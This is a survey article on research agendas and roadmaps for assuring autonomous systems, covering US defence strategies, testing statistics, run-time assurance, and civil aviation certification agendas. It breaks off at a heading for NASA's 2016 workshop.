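# Research Agendas for Assured Autonomy: How Governments, Industry and Universities Have Set Priorities for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems

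## What assured autonomy means and how research agendas are made

Assured autonomy is the field of engineering research that aims to give people justified confidence in machines that act with little or no direct human control, such as self-driving cars, delivery drones and uncrewed ships. It draws on software engineering, control theory, machine learning and safety regulation. Since about 2010, defence departments, aviation agencies and groups of researchers have published research agendas for the field, which set out the problems they think someone should study. An agenda that also orders the work by date, dependency or responsible body is called a roadmap.

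### The basic terms

The US Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015) distinguishes automated systems, which carry out well-defined tasks with predetermined responses, from autonomous systems, which can respond to situations that their designers neither programmed nor anticipated. Cruise control is automated. It holds the speed that the driver has set, even if a fallen tree is blocking the road. A self-driving taxi needs autonomy because it has to stop or find a way round the tree, although no engineer wrote a rule for that tree on that street.

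The motor industry's scale of automation instead measures how much a human has to supervise. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) explained in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that a Level 2 system needs an alert driver at all times, while a Level 4 system drives unsupervised under certain conditions. Level 5, driving without human input under all conditions, does not yet exist. The example from here on is a Level 4 taxi.

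Much of the difficulty with such a car comes from its learning-enabled components, the parts that learn their behaviour from data or experience. Sandeep Neema (2017) gave the example of brakes in *Assured Autonomy*, a briefing for researchers who might seek money from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Engineers can provide safety assurance when a driver presses a pedal and a wire carries the command to the brakes, but Neema judged that they could not when a camera, a trained neural network and a controller that learns the car's dynamics replace the driver.

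Assurance here means justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in a stated context. The definition includes the context because, as *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) observed, an assurance argument is useful only for the environment, assumptions and threats its makers had in mind. Evidence that the taxi drives well in Phoenix does little to show that it will drive well in Chicago in January. Assurance also differs from trust, which the Department of Defense working group treated as a state of the user's mind. A passenger may trust a car more or less than it deserves.

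Engineers justify confidence in a system with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. The form grew out of the safety case, which European industries had long used for nuclear power stations and transport systems. For the taxi, the top claim might be that the car can carry passengers on the surface streets of Phoenix without a driver and without unreasonable risk. Narrower claims would support it, for instance that the car detects pedestrians at night and that it pulls over safely when a sensor fails. Each claim needs its own evidence, some from track tests or simulation and some perhaps from formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of the system satisfies a stated property. A reviewer can then challenge a particular step in the argument, which is hard to do with test reports alone.

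Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification describes what people need. Suppose the specification requires a self-driving taxi to stop at every red light. Verification would check whether it does. Validation might reveal that the requirement is wrong, because police officers sometimes wave traffic through red lights. The US military groups verification and validation with test and evaluation under the abbreviation TEVV.

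A car can pass all of this and still lack permission to operate. Certification is an authority's formal acceptance that a system meets the requirements for use. According to the Department of Defense working group, TEVV supplies the evidence in US military programmes, and a certification board and then a senior decision-maker judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Why testing alone is not enough

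One obstacle to gathering evidence about a car by driving it is the number of situations it could meet. Suppose a street scene has 30 features that may each be present or absent, such as rain, low sun, a cyclist on the left or a worn lane marking. They combine in more than a billion ways, and testing one combination every second would take 34 years. Each further feature doubles the total. Real streets are harder to cover, because the car's response may also depend on what happened a minute ago and other drivers react to what the car does.

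The Department of Defense group, which called this problem state-space explosion, acknowledged that engineers do not test ordinary software exhaustively either. They use quality steps and checklists to raise confidence in it, and they have relied on a human operator to catch the problems they miss, but a driverless taxi has no driver to do this.

The other obstacle is that the worst failures are rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, asked how many miles of test driving would show that self-driving cars are safe. Their benchmark was the death rate with human drivers, which in the US in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, or 32,719 deaths over nearly 3 trillion miles.

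The most favourable case is a fleet that never kills anyone. Let *r* be the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without such a failure is then (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below *r*, the tester needs a distance so long that a car with a rate of exactly *r* would get through it cleanly only 5 per cent of the time:

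$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and, when *r* is tiny, ln(1 − *r*) is very close to −*r*. If *r* is 1.09 per 100 million miles, *n* is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour covers about 22 million miles a year, so it would need 12.5 years to drive that far. The safety researcher Koopman uses the same rule with round numbers in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, where showing a rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles takes 300 million miles without a death.

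By the same formula, even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only about a 22 per cent chance of driving the 275 million miles without a death.

Showing that the cars are *better* than people takes far longer, because the tester now has to tell two small rates apart. Take cars that are 20 per cent safer, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. Over 275 million miles human driving would produce about 3 deaths on average and the cars about 2.4, and chance easily swamps a difference of that size. Kalra and Paddock give the distance needed as

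$$n = \lambda_1\left(\frac{z_\alpha + z_\beta}{\lambda_0 - \lambda_1}\right)^2$$

Here λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the cars' rate. The value of *z*<sub>α</sub> is 1.645, which sets the confidence at 95 per cent, and *z*<sub>β</sub> is 0.842, which gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The test requires about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years of driving for the 100-car fleet. Over that distance, about 124 deaths would be expected at the human rate and 99 at the cars' rate, and the difference of 25 is clearly larger than the random scatter of about 10. A 50 per cent chance of detection would require only 5 billion miles. Because the formula squares the gap between the rates, small improvements are much harder to show, and cars only 5 per cent safer would need 215 billion miles.

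Those numbers are for deaths and modest improvements. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, and showing a 20 per cent improvement in them would take 161 million miles. Larger improvements would take fewer miles to show. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly RAND's minimum. The company reports 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. It still regards the distance as too short for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. IIHS researchers screened the federal crash reports themselves and found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. The injury result therefore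 does not depend on Waymo's own analysis, though both studies use mileage that Waymo supplied.

So driving can show that a robotaxi injures fewer people, but only if the company already has a large fleet on the road. Kalra (2016) anticipated this in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, noting that 10,000 cars would cover in about six weeks what 100 cars would cover in 12 years, and that widespread deployment would therefore be the true test. That is little help to a regulator deciding whether to allow the first thousand cars. Software changes add another difficulty, because the RAND formulas assume a single failure rate, whereas Waymo pools the miles from successive releases. To decide whether a new release is ready, Waymo relies on a prior safety evaluation and a safety case.

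The human-driving benchmark is less of a problem than it might have been. Kalra and Paddock worried that human driving would keep getting safer, as it had since 1994, but the 2025 rate was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). But Koopman points out that new cars are much safer than the average car on the road, which is about 12 years old. A comparison with new human-driven cars would set a stricter standard.

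Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers needed other sources of evidence, such as simulation, mathematical modelling, scenario tests and pilot studies, and that some uncertainty would remain even then. Research agendas for assured autonomy are largely about making such evidence credible. They also cover methods used after release. In run-time assurance, a monitor switches the system to a trusted fallback before it breaks a safety limit. In continual assurance, engineers provisionally assure the system at design time and update that assurance while the system operates.

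### Who writes the agendas, and who can act on them

Four kinds of document set priorities for this research, and they differ most in how close their authors stand to the money.

Researchers who write workshop reports are usually the furthest from funding decisions. They meet, agree on a list of problems and publish it. Topcu and colleagues wrote their report with support from the National Science Foundation and hoped that government agencies would use the findings to build research programmes. The seven organisers all came from universities or a university laboratory. Their main proposal was a network of institutes on autonomy, which only research sponsors could create. People who write such reports know the field well, but they may also apply later for the money they recommend.

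An agency investment strategy is written within the organisation that will spend the money. Staff from the Army, Navy and Air Force laboratories, test centres and other defence bodies wrote the Department of Defense's 2015 strategy to align the department's research programmes with five shared goals. A laboratory can act on such a strategy by redirecting its own projects. However, the 2015 strategy provides no funding, and a laboratory with other priorities can carry on as before.

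Governments also commission studies from outside experts. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reported in 2012 on the role of autonomy in military systems. It recommended that the under secretary in charge of acquisition create test techniques suited to autonomous systems. Such recommendations are addressed to a specific official, who has the power to carry them out but is not required to.

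A solicitation is a public call for proposals that states what a funder will pay for. Programme managers write it, and researchers respond by applying. It is the most concrete of the four because applicants need to know how the funder will judge them. Neema, for example, asked proposers to explain how they would keep the overhead of safety monitoring below 10 per cent of the system's normal resource use.

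### From an agenda to a system in use

The usual route from an agenda to practice is slow. A programme manager takes up a problem, secures a budget and issues a solicitation. Teams compete for funding, and the winners build methods or tools. These reach practice when a manufacturer adopts a tool or a certification authority accepts the evidence it produces, and both still have to be persuaded after a successful demonstration. Under the schedule Neema presented in 2017, teams would start work in 2018 and give their final demonstration in 2022, seven years after the defence strategy appeared.

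It is harder to tell whether an agenda caused any of this. Four kinds of evidence are relevant, and the 2015 strategy and DARPA's 2017 programme are convenient cases for testing each.

Citations are the easiest evidence of influence to find. Neema quoted the 2015 strategy near the start of the briefing, next to a 2016 Defense Science Board study and RAND's figure of 11 billion miles. This shows that the funder knew the documents and thought they would persuade an audience, but not that they shaped the programme, since a manager who has already settled on a plan will also look for respectable support. The passage quoted from the strategy states that existing test methods are insufficient, but includes none of the strategy's goals.

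Goals that reappear in a solicitation are better evidence, because they concern what the funder is paying for. The 2015 strategy called for real-time monitoring with recovery from failures and for reusable assurance cases. DARPA's programme closely resembled this, with one technical area for monitoring and another for assurance cases that software evaluates during operation. But both ideas predate 2015, so the two documents may have drawn on the same literature. A match is stronger evidence when the shared goal is unusual. It is also informative when a goal does not reappear as a separate technical area, as happened at DARPA with the strategy's first goal, better methods for writing requirements.

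If the same people wrote the agenda and the solicitation, they could have carried ideas from one to the other. That would not show that the agenda mattered, because they might have put the same ideas in the solicitation without ever publishing the agenda. In this case, evidence of shared authorship is missing. The Department of Defense strategy does not list Neema among its contributors or DARPA among the organisations in its working group.

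Unlike the other three, a change in a budget line shows that planned spending moved. It seldom shows why, and an agency can relabel existing work to fit a new heading. The order of events also needs checking, because a funding decision can come before the agenda and lead to it. In April 2011 the US Secretary of Defense made autonomy one of seven priority areas for science and technology investment in the plan for fiscal years 2013 to 2017. The department then set up a steering body for each area, and the one for autonomy created the working group that wrote the 2015 strategy.

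## US defence roadmaps, 2009 to 2016

The Pentagon's 2009 plan for uncrewed vehicles listed 27 funded acquisition programmes and 111 other systems, from the Global Hawk reconnaissance aircraft to bomb-disposal robots. Few of them could do much without a human controller. Over the next seven years, defence officials and their advisers wrote a series of documents on what would have to change before the military could rely on more independent machines. They repeatedly cited the lack of good ways to test and verify such machines.

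### The test roadmap

One of the 2009 plan's eight goals was to make sure test facilities kept up with the vehicles. In 2010 a team drafted a separate roadmap for this goal, to guide research spending on test technology. Tenorio, a contractor who supported the work, presented it as a draft that the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center had not yet vetted.

The draft had three horizons of about five years each. Until about 2015, testers would deal with single, partly autonomous vehicles on simple missions in simple surroundings. In the second horizon, they would deal with teams of vehicles on harder missions. From about 2020 to 2025, they would face groups of vehicles that collaborate on complex missions in complex environments. The tools they would need hardly changed from one horizon to the next: emulators for the mission and the environment, test beds, and ways to predict and assess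 behaviour. However, these tools would have to handle more and more machines acting together.

The team took its dates from the vehicle plan. It looked for systems whose development had not ended, because new test technology could help those most, and found 16 among the funded programmes and 82 among the others. Using these dates is sensible because a test range has to be ready when the vehicle arrives, but a delivery date does not show how long it will take to invent a way of testing the vehicle. Range managers could use the roadmap to predict what kind of tool they would need in 2018, but not whether anyone would know how to build it. Tenorio conceded that the roadmap did not rest on clearly understood methods for testing autonomy.

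### Was verification the bottleneck?

In *Technology Horizons*, the Air Force's 2010 statement of research priorities for the next twenty years, Dahm made the bolder claim that engineers could already build highly autonomous systems but lacked the verification and validation methods needed to certify any but the less autonomous ones. If he was right, spending on more advanced systems would produce systems that nobody could approve, and the research budget ought to shift towards assurance.

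The Secretary of Defense's memo of 19 April 2011 made autonomy as a whole one of seven science priorities. The steering council that followed, later renamed the Autonomy Community of Interest, divided the field into four technical areas. Three covered machines' ability to perceive and reason, to work in teams, and to work with people, and the fourth covered test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV).

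The Defense Science Board's study of the subject began with terms of reference dated March 2010, a year before the memo, and ended with a report in July 2012. The memo therefore could not have prompted the study or drawn on its finished report. The board started from the view that no machine or soldier is truly autonomous. It wanted designers to decide which tasks people and machines should each do, at which level of command, and how responsibility should move between them during a mission.

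Besides calling for test techniques suited to autonomy, the board recommended that the armed services buy autonomy software separately from the vehicle that carries it. It had found that hardware dominated the milestones in acquisition programmes, and that developers often treated the software as something they could add later. With a separate contract, testers could start on the software before the vehicle existed and perhaps reuse some of their results on the next vehicle. Young (2016), in *Autonomy Test & Evaluation Verification & Validation (ATEVV) Challenge Area*, quoted this recommendation to a conference of testers and added that it might be hard to carry out. Young, of the Army Research Laboratory, co-chaired the working group that wrote the 2015 strategy.

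The board also reported that the autonomy then in the field had bypassed the formal test process because commanders in the recent wars needed it quickly. This complicates Dahm's claim, because a lack of verification methods had not kept those systems out of use. They had little autonomy, though, so they are weak evidence about the more capable systems that Dahm had in mind. The Department of Defense working group also found that fielded systems coped badly with changing conditions, which complicates the claim further because it is a shortage of capability. The shortages of verification methods and capability were both real, and nobody had tested Dahm's ranking of them.

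### The 2015 strategy

The working group ran several workshops in fiscal year 2013 and published its strategy in May 2015. Ten charter members came from the service laboratories, two intelligence offices, an Army evaluation centre and other defence bodies. Eighteen further contributors included two from Carnegie Mellon University and seven from the Air Force Research Laboratory. Matthew Clark of that laboratory co-chaired the group. He was also first author of the 2013 study that supplied the strategy's definition of run-time assurance, so part of the agenda described work its authors were already doing.

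The strategy begins with four challenges. The first is state-space explosion, in which even a small set of conditions can produce an unmanageable number of combinations. For example, ten factors with four possible settings each can combine in 4<sup>10</sup> (about a million) ways, and a simulator that runs one combination per second would need 12 days to run them all.

But an autonomous system may not respond the same way each time. If it fails in 1 per cent of the repeats of some scenario, testers have to repeat that scenario about 300 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure. If they do this for every scenario, the 12 days become ten years. The response may also depend on what happened earlier. If a scenario consists of three successive moments, and any of the million combinations can occur at each, there are about 10<sup>18</sup> scenarios. A computer that ran a million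 of them per second would need more than 36,000 years to run each one once.

Ten factors is also a modest number. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists nine or more for weather alone, and puts the total number of combinations for a military system at billions to trillions. Testers can run a sample instead of trying every combination. With ten factors of four settings each, a few dozen well-chosen tests cover every possible pair of settings and will expose most faults that two settings cause together, but they can easily miss a fault that needs four particular settings at once.

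The second challenge, unpredictable environments, makes the first worse because enemies and bystanders react to the machine. The third is emergent behaviour, in which systems that work properly on their own produce an unintended result together. For instance, two delivery robots that always give way could block a corridor indefinitely.

The fourth challenge is communication between people and machines. The working group argued that operators had not needed to trust a certified system, because testers had already tried it in every possible situation. It said this approach would no longer work. That overstates the change, since the group itself accepted that nobody tests ordinary software exhaustively. The practical difficulty remains that operators need to know when to rely on the machine and when to take over.

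After the challenges, the group listed six gaps in the department's methods and facilities, then five research goals. It did not say which goal addresses which gap, so the pairing below is based on the content of each goal.

| Gap in 2015 | What was missing | Goals that respond to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Verifiable requirements | Clear, testable statements of what the system must do, and in what environment | Goal 1: tools for writing and analysing requirements |
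| 2. Modelling, design and interface standards | A way to trace a requirement through the models to the finished software | Goal 2: design methods that produce evidence at every level; also Goal 1 |
| 3. Test capabilities | Ranges, test beds and skills for systems that learn and adapt | Goal 3: evidence that accumulates from early research to operational tests; also Goal 2 |
| 4. Reliance on human operators | A replacement for the person who copes when the software cannot | Goal 4, in part |
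| 5. Run-time verification | Monitoring and bounding of the system after deployment | Goal 4: prediction and recovery during operation |
| 6. Reuse of evidence | Test results and safety arguments that serve more than one system | Goal 5: reusable assurance arguments; also Goal 3 |

Goal 1 would replace a requirement such as "avoid obstacles" with a sentence in restricted English that software can translate into logic, for example "when an obstacle is less than 12 metres ahead, the vehicle shall apply full braking". A tool could then detect conflicts with other requirements, such as a limit on braking for passenger comfort, and generate tests just below and just above 12 metres. The group wanted equally careful models of the environment, because a requirement is hard to verify if nobody has written down where it applies.

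Goal 2 relies on assume-guarantee reasoning, in which engineers verify components separately and then check that they fit together. For example, a vehicle's camera software might guarantee to report any obstacle within 40 metres, assuming clear weather. The braking software might guarantee to stop in time, assuming that obstacles are reported when they are at least 12 metres away. The first guarantee satisfies the second assumption, so the engineers can conclude that the vehicle stops in clear weather. If each component has a thousand states, they have examined two thousand states instead of a million combinations. The conclusion can still fail if they overlooked an assumption, such as that the lens is free of mud.

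Under Goal 3, laboratories would record simulations and early tests in standard formats, so that the results would still count as evidence when the finished system reached a test range. Most testing would then happen before the complete system was assembled. Combining the results would also require research. The group warned that statisticians did not yet have the mathematics to plan an affordable set of tests for software whose responses vary.

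Goal 5 was to develop standard templates for assurance cases and to research ways of checking that an argument is itself valid. A related and unusual idea in the strategy's vision of the future was that a system's past performance would create a precedent, as in case law, and its training could count towards certification. The department paid the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, to study this idea by comparing the training record of a learning algorithm with the competence of a human operator. Young reported in March 2016 that there were no plans for further studies once this one was finished.

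No goal fully answers the fourth gap. The group quoted a 2014 National Research Council study of civil aviation, which warned that a method for assessing intelligent software would still not assess the crew and the software together. Goal 4 provides a substitute for the operator as the emergency backstop, but it does not show whether an operator and a machine understand each other. Perhaps the group left that to the Community of Interest's separate group on human interaction. If so, neither group covered the evaluation of teams that combine people and machines.

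### How run-time assurance works

Goal 4 departed most from existing practice. Its premise is that even if engineers can never verify a complicated controller, they can verify a much simpler mechanism that can override it.

The design starts with an untrusted component, such as a neural network that steers a vehicle and sets its speed. The component drives the vehicle as long as nothing goes wrong, and it can be as complicated as its designers like.

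Engineers have certified a monitor that runs alongside the network. On every cycle, the monitor reads the vehicle's state, such as its speed and distance to the nearest obstacle, and compares it with a set of limits. It only has to determine whether the vehicle could still avoid danger, not whether the network's plan is good.

The switching rule has to allow time for recovery. The monitor therefore takes control from the untrusted component before the vehicle breaks a safety limit, when the remaining margin is only just enough to recover.

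Control then passes to a trusted fallback, which the strategy divides into two parts. A transition component brings the system into a condition that a simple controller can manage, and a baseline component then keeps the essential functions going. In a ground vehicle, both parts may only need to brake. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its transition component might have to level the wings before a basic autopilot can hold altitude.

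Braking makes a convenient worked example. A vehicle travels at speed *v* = 10 m/s (36 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes slow it at *a* = 5 m/s², and *t* = 0.2 seconds pass between the monitor's decision and the moment the brakes take hold. The distance it needs is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 10 \times 0.2 + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 5} = 2 + 10 = 12 \text{ metres}$$

The monitor therefore has to switch before the gap falls to 12 metres. If it switches at 11 metres, the vehicle still brakes but hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s. A real monitor needs extra room because it checks only at intervals. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, the vehicle covers a metre between checks, so the monitor should switch at 13 metres, or earlier if the network might be accelerating the vehicle. The limit also has to change with speed, because at 20 m/s the stopping distance is 44 metres.

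This calculation does not include the neural network. The vehicle stops in time however badly the network drives, provided that the monitor, brakes and sensors work as the engineers assumed. The engineers still have to verify the monitor and the fallback before deployment, but both are small and predictable.

The assumption about the sensors is the hardest to defend. If the distance sensor reads 2 metres too long, the monitor switches at a reading of 13 metres when the true gap is 11, which leads to the collision just described. Engineers can allow for an error of known size by adding it to the limit, but this does not help when the sensor misses an obstacle altogether, because the monitor then registers an empty road and never switches. If the monitor gets its distances from the same neural network that drives the vehicle, the safety argument again depends on the component that nobody could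 certify. A separate radar would help, as long as it still works in the conditions that cause the camera to fail.

The distance at which the monitor must act also depends on the road and the obstacle's motion. On a wet road that halves the braking, the vehicle needs 22 metres to stop. On a dry road, an obstacle approaching at 5 m/s covers 11 metres in the 2.2 seconds the vehicle takes to stop, so the monitor has to act at 23 metres. Designers could set the limit for the worst case, but the vehicle would then brake repeatedly in ordinary traffic. Run-time assurance limits the harm a poor controller can do, but it does not improve the controller, and a vehicle that has stopped safely has still not completed its task.

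### Spending on autonomy and on its assurance

The 2015 strategy came without funding, and assurance already had a small share of the research budget. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) put the department's planned science and technology spending on autonomy at $149 million for fiscal year 2015. About $9 million of this, or 6 per cent, appears to have been for testing and verification. The 2015 budget request predates the strategy, so it serves as a baseline. A year later, Young similarly put the share of autonomy development going to new TEVV methods at only 6 to 9 per cent.

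*DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Kearns, 2018) put the total for fiscal year 2018 at about $520 million. That looks like an increase of three and a half times, but Kearns included "ancillary" spending, which Bornstein may not have counted. Kearns gave no amount for assurance but described dedicated research on it as an area of low investment, so the people coordinating the field still saw a funding problem three years after the strategy.

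Kearns noted that programmes in other categories also contained some verification research, so the shares probably understate the effort somewhat. The research totals also do not show what acquisition programmes paid to test particular vehicles. The Test Resource Management Center invests in infrastructure for testing autonomy, including computing services and data management tools, but the 2025 guidebook does not give the amounts. The department's total spending on assurance is therefore unclear.

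Even so, 6 per cent is hard to reconcile with the view that verification held autonomy back. Kearns and Young, who knew what the work cost, both presented the low figure as a concern. This weakens one possible explanation, that verification research is cheap because it needs mathematicians and computers more than fleets of robots.

The working group had little money of its own, so it relied on small proposals and other organisations' budgets. Young's list from March 2016 includes a proposed starter project on requirements (Goal 1), in which naval intelligence would write a generic set of testable requirements, the Naval Research Laboratory would survey the analysis tools, and the Army Research Laboratory would check the performance measures. A university research project funded through the Office of Naval Research covered mathematical frameworks for verifying systems that learn (Goal 2).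 A study by the Georgia Tech Research Institute examined what autonomy would mean for the department's test ranges (Goal 3).

Young listed no new activity under Goal 4, although the Navy's university project was also to cover verification during operation. The group was drafting a follow-on roadmap to turn the five goals into a programme shared between the services. The roadmap had 18 projects so far and was due in June 2016.

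Britain's defence laboratory, which was outside the working group, also used the strategy as the starting point for engineering guidance on autonomous functions in military systems. The Defense Science Board published a second study of autonomy in 2016, and DARPA quoted both the strategy and this study when it presented its own assurance programme in 2017.

### The 2015 gaps, ten years on

The September 2025 guidebook is the best public evidence of what became of the six gaps. The Pentagon's office for developmental testing wrote it for the people who plan and run tests. It cites the 2015 strategy for the principle that test engineers should take part from the requirements stage through deployment and beyond. The guidebook offers advice rather than an audit of progress, so it does not count how often each problem occurs. But the office drew up the list of challenges with testers and autonomy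 researchers, so a gap that still appears there is unlikely to have closed.

The first gap, in requirements, is still open. The guidebook reports that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable, which is close to the complaint made in 2015. Its example is a robot arm that has to pick up a tool. Engineers may write that the arm shall not touch objects and that it shall grasp the tool, which is contradictory because the tool is an object. If they list the forbidden objects instead, an object missing from the list will eventually appear on the bench. Or they may delete the requirement as untestable. A 2024 standard for describing robot tasks offers some help, but the standards under development describe only simple tasks.

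The second gap, the lack of design and interface standards, has seen more progress. US law now requires a modular approach, in which the government owns the interfaces between components, so that testers can attach the same instruments to different systems. This also partly fulfils the Defense Science Board's 2012 advice to separate the software from the vehicle. However, modules can hide how components depend on each other, and the data they produce have no common standard. Contractors use their own labels and formats, which testers may not understand.

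The third gap, in test facilities, remains. The Department of Defense guidebook describes existing test infrastructure as outdated, and simulations realistic enough for autonomous systems as undeveloped or in their infancy. Test ranges lack the tools to evaluate how interconnected autonomous systems behave together. The 2010 draft roadmap had scheduled those tools for its final planning period, which ended in 2025. The working group had also planned to compile a database of the department's test infrastructure. In 2025 the guidebook's chapter on ranges, tools and test organisations had yet to be published, as an addendum.

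Testers now have a more definite method for dealing with state-space explosion, though. They first run very large numbers of cheap simulations on single components. They set aside the conditions in which the system clearly succeeds or fails, and use their expensive field tests on the rest. For the braking vehicle, they would run few tests with the obstacle 50 metres away and many around 12 metres. If a field test contradicts the simulations, they correct the model and run the simulations again. The weakness is that they choose the field tests using the same model they are trying to check. If the model wrongly predicts clear success or failure under some condition, they will run few or no field tests there.

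The fourth gap, dependence on human operators, remains the least settled. Measures of how well people and machines work as a team are immature, and most suit only a single test. The guidebook uses missile defence to show why keeping a person in charge may not help. The operator has so little time to respond to an incoming missile that he or she may fail to act or accept whatever the machine proposes. Testing the software and the operator separately would reveal neither problem.

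Run-time assurance, the fifth gap, has moved from a research goal to standard advice, and the guidebook recommends it for 12 of its 15 challenges. In 2015 the working group wanted it mainly so that the military could field systems that nobody had fully tested. The guidebook presents it largely as a way to make testing safer, since a monitor that can recover the vehicle lets testers try riskier manoeuvres. Defining the safety limits is still a significant challenge, as is checking many of them in real time. The monitor also uses computing power and needs verification of its own. The gap in methods has narrowed, but the guidebook offers no evidence of how common these methods are in deployed systems.

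Assurance cases have had similar success, and testers can now use templates and software tools for them, including one from NASA. These partly close the sixth gap. The guidebook recommends assurance cases for 13 of the 15 challenges but warns that they take a lot of time and that it is hard to judge how much confidence a finished case deserves. The working group's idea of licensing machines like human trainees also survives, as task-based certification. A system would earn approval for one task at a time, and the approvals would widen as it improved.

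The guidebook also covers a problem that is missing from the six gaps. The concern in 2015 was systems that keep learning after deployment, which are still uncommon. Much of the present difficulty comes from components trained before deployment on data that may not resemble wartime conditions. Adversaries hide their equipment and tactics, so the data for the most important missions are the hardest to get. A contractor that has suitable data may call them proprietary and refuse to show them to the government's testers.

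## Agendas for civil aviation and spaceflight, from 2014

Research agendas for civil aviation have concentrated on what evidence a certification authority could accept, because an authority has to certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, and again if the manufacturer adds software that learned its task. US commanders in the recent wars, by contrast, could field machines that had skipped the formal test process.

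### How aviation approves software

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies civil aircraft in the United States, and its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes the usual process. Engineers start with requirements for the whole aircraft, derive requirements for each system from these, and then derive requirements for each piece of hardware or software from those of its system. At every step they show that the lower requirements serve the higher ones. They then test in the opposite order, from single items up to the whole aircraft.

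Suppose an aircraft has to warn pilots who are about to land with the wheels up. The system requirement might be a horn that sounds below 800 feet unless the wheels are locked down. The software requirement would then be to check the readings from the altimeter and the lock sensor. A reviewer can trace a line of code through these requirements to its purpose, and can question any line that no requirement explains. How much checking the software needs depends on its design assurance level. The five levels are based on the damage a failure could do, from catastrophic to no effect on safety.

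Suppose an aircraft has to find the runway with a camera. Engineers can require it to find the runway, but they cannot specify which patterns of pixels make up a runway at dusk in the rain, so they train a neural network on labelled images. The network's weights replace the lowest-level requirements, and nobody can trace them to anything an engineer wrote. The FAA notes that conventional methods can still verify that the aircraft's computer runs the trained network correctly, because the network is a mathematical function, but these methods cannot show that the function finds runways.

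The usual analysis of failures has the same problem. Engineers list the ways a part could fail and work out the effects of each, but they may be unable to predict a network's odd behaviour. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concludes that evidence has to come from earlier in development. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators that nobody can separate such a model's behaviour from the data and training that produced it, so an authority needs to know how the developer selected and labelled the data.

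### The National Research Council's agenda

Ten years before the FAA's roadmap, the National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) set out a research agenda for the same problem, drawn up by a committee of outside experts. It covered what the committee called increasingly autonomous systems, which lie between today's autopilots and aircraft that need no pilot. The committee was most concerned about adaptive or nondeterministic systems. An adaptive system changes its response to the same inputs as it gains experience. A nondeterministic system may respond differently to identical inputs even if it has learned nothing in between. In both cases, passing a test is weaker evidence of how the system will behave later.

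The committee identified 14 barriers. Eight were technical, four concerned regulation, and the other two were law and public opinion. Some were specific to aviation. For instance, many safety standards protect the people on board, but an aircraft with nobody on board mainly endangers people on the ground and in other aircraft.

The committee did not rank the 14, but it considered four particularly challenging: the certification process, decision making by adaptive or nondeterministic systems, trust in those systems, and verification and validation. The limits of machine perception were not among the four. The committee thus came close to Dahm's view that a lack of assurance methods mattered more than a lack of capability, although it too relied on expert judgement.

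It then recommended eight research projects.

| Project | What researchers would develop | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of adaptive/nondeterministic systems | Ways to describe and limit behaviour over the whole life of a system | Most urgent and difficult |
| Operation without continuous human oversight | Designs that can run for long periods without a person watching | Most urgent and difficult |
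| Modelling and simulation | Theory and methods for using simulation to mature new systems | Most urgent and difficult |
| Verification, validation and certification | Standards and processes for approval | Most urgent and difficult |
| Nontraditional methods and technologies | Ways to accept open-source software and consumer electronics | High priority |
| Roles of personnel and systems | A new division of work between people and machines | High priority |
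| Safety and efficiency | Knowledge of where autonomy would improve aviation | High priority |
| Stakeholder trust | Processes that give the people affected reason to trust a system | High priority |

After briefings from experts, each member of the National Research Council committee wrote a list of priorities, and the committee then agreed on the eight research projects in discussion. It considered ranking them by their benefits or by the number of barriers each would address. Neither method worked well, because most projects offered several benefits and addressed several barriers, and advanced systems would need the results of all eight. The committee chose difficulty and urgency as its criteria instead, since these affect how much time and money a project needs and when aviation can use its results.

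The committee put a project in the lower group if it was less urgent, less difficult or both, so a sponsor cannot tell from the grouping which of these applied to the project on stakeholder trust. The committee also did not rank the projects within either group.

The individual tasks are more useful to a researcher. In the project on behaviour, the committee asked for methods that go beyond feeding a system inputs and checking its outputs, because faster computers would not keep up with the exponential growth in combinations to test. It also said that engineers' tools often assume linear systems and bell-shaped uncertainty, assumptions that don't suit software that learns.

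The project on oversight concerned systems that people supervise only part of the time. An operator might check the system every 15 minutes, or only when it raises an alert. Existing autopilots disengage when they meet a failure they cannot handle, which can suddenly leave the pilot with more work than anyone can manage. The committee wanted systems that could determine the extent of the failure and recover. It warned that the FAA had always presumed continuous human control and would need new expertise before it could write rules for systems that operate without such control.

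The committee preferred simulation modules that different organisations could build and connect, because a single simulator meant to answer every question would be expensive and hard to access. It also wanted a process for accrediting the models, because even a large number of simulated flights would be weak evidence without one.

### NASA's 2016 workshop

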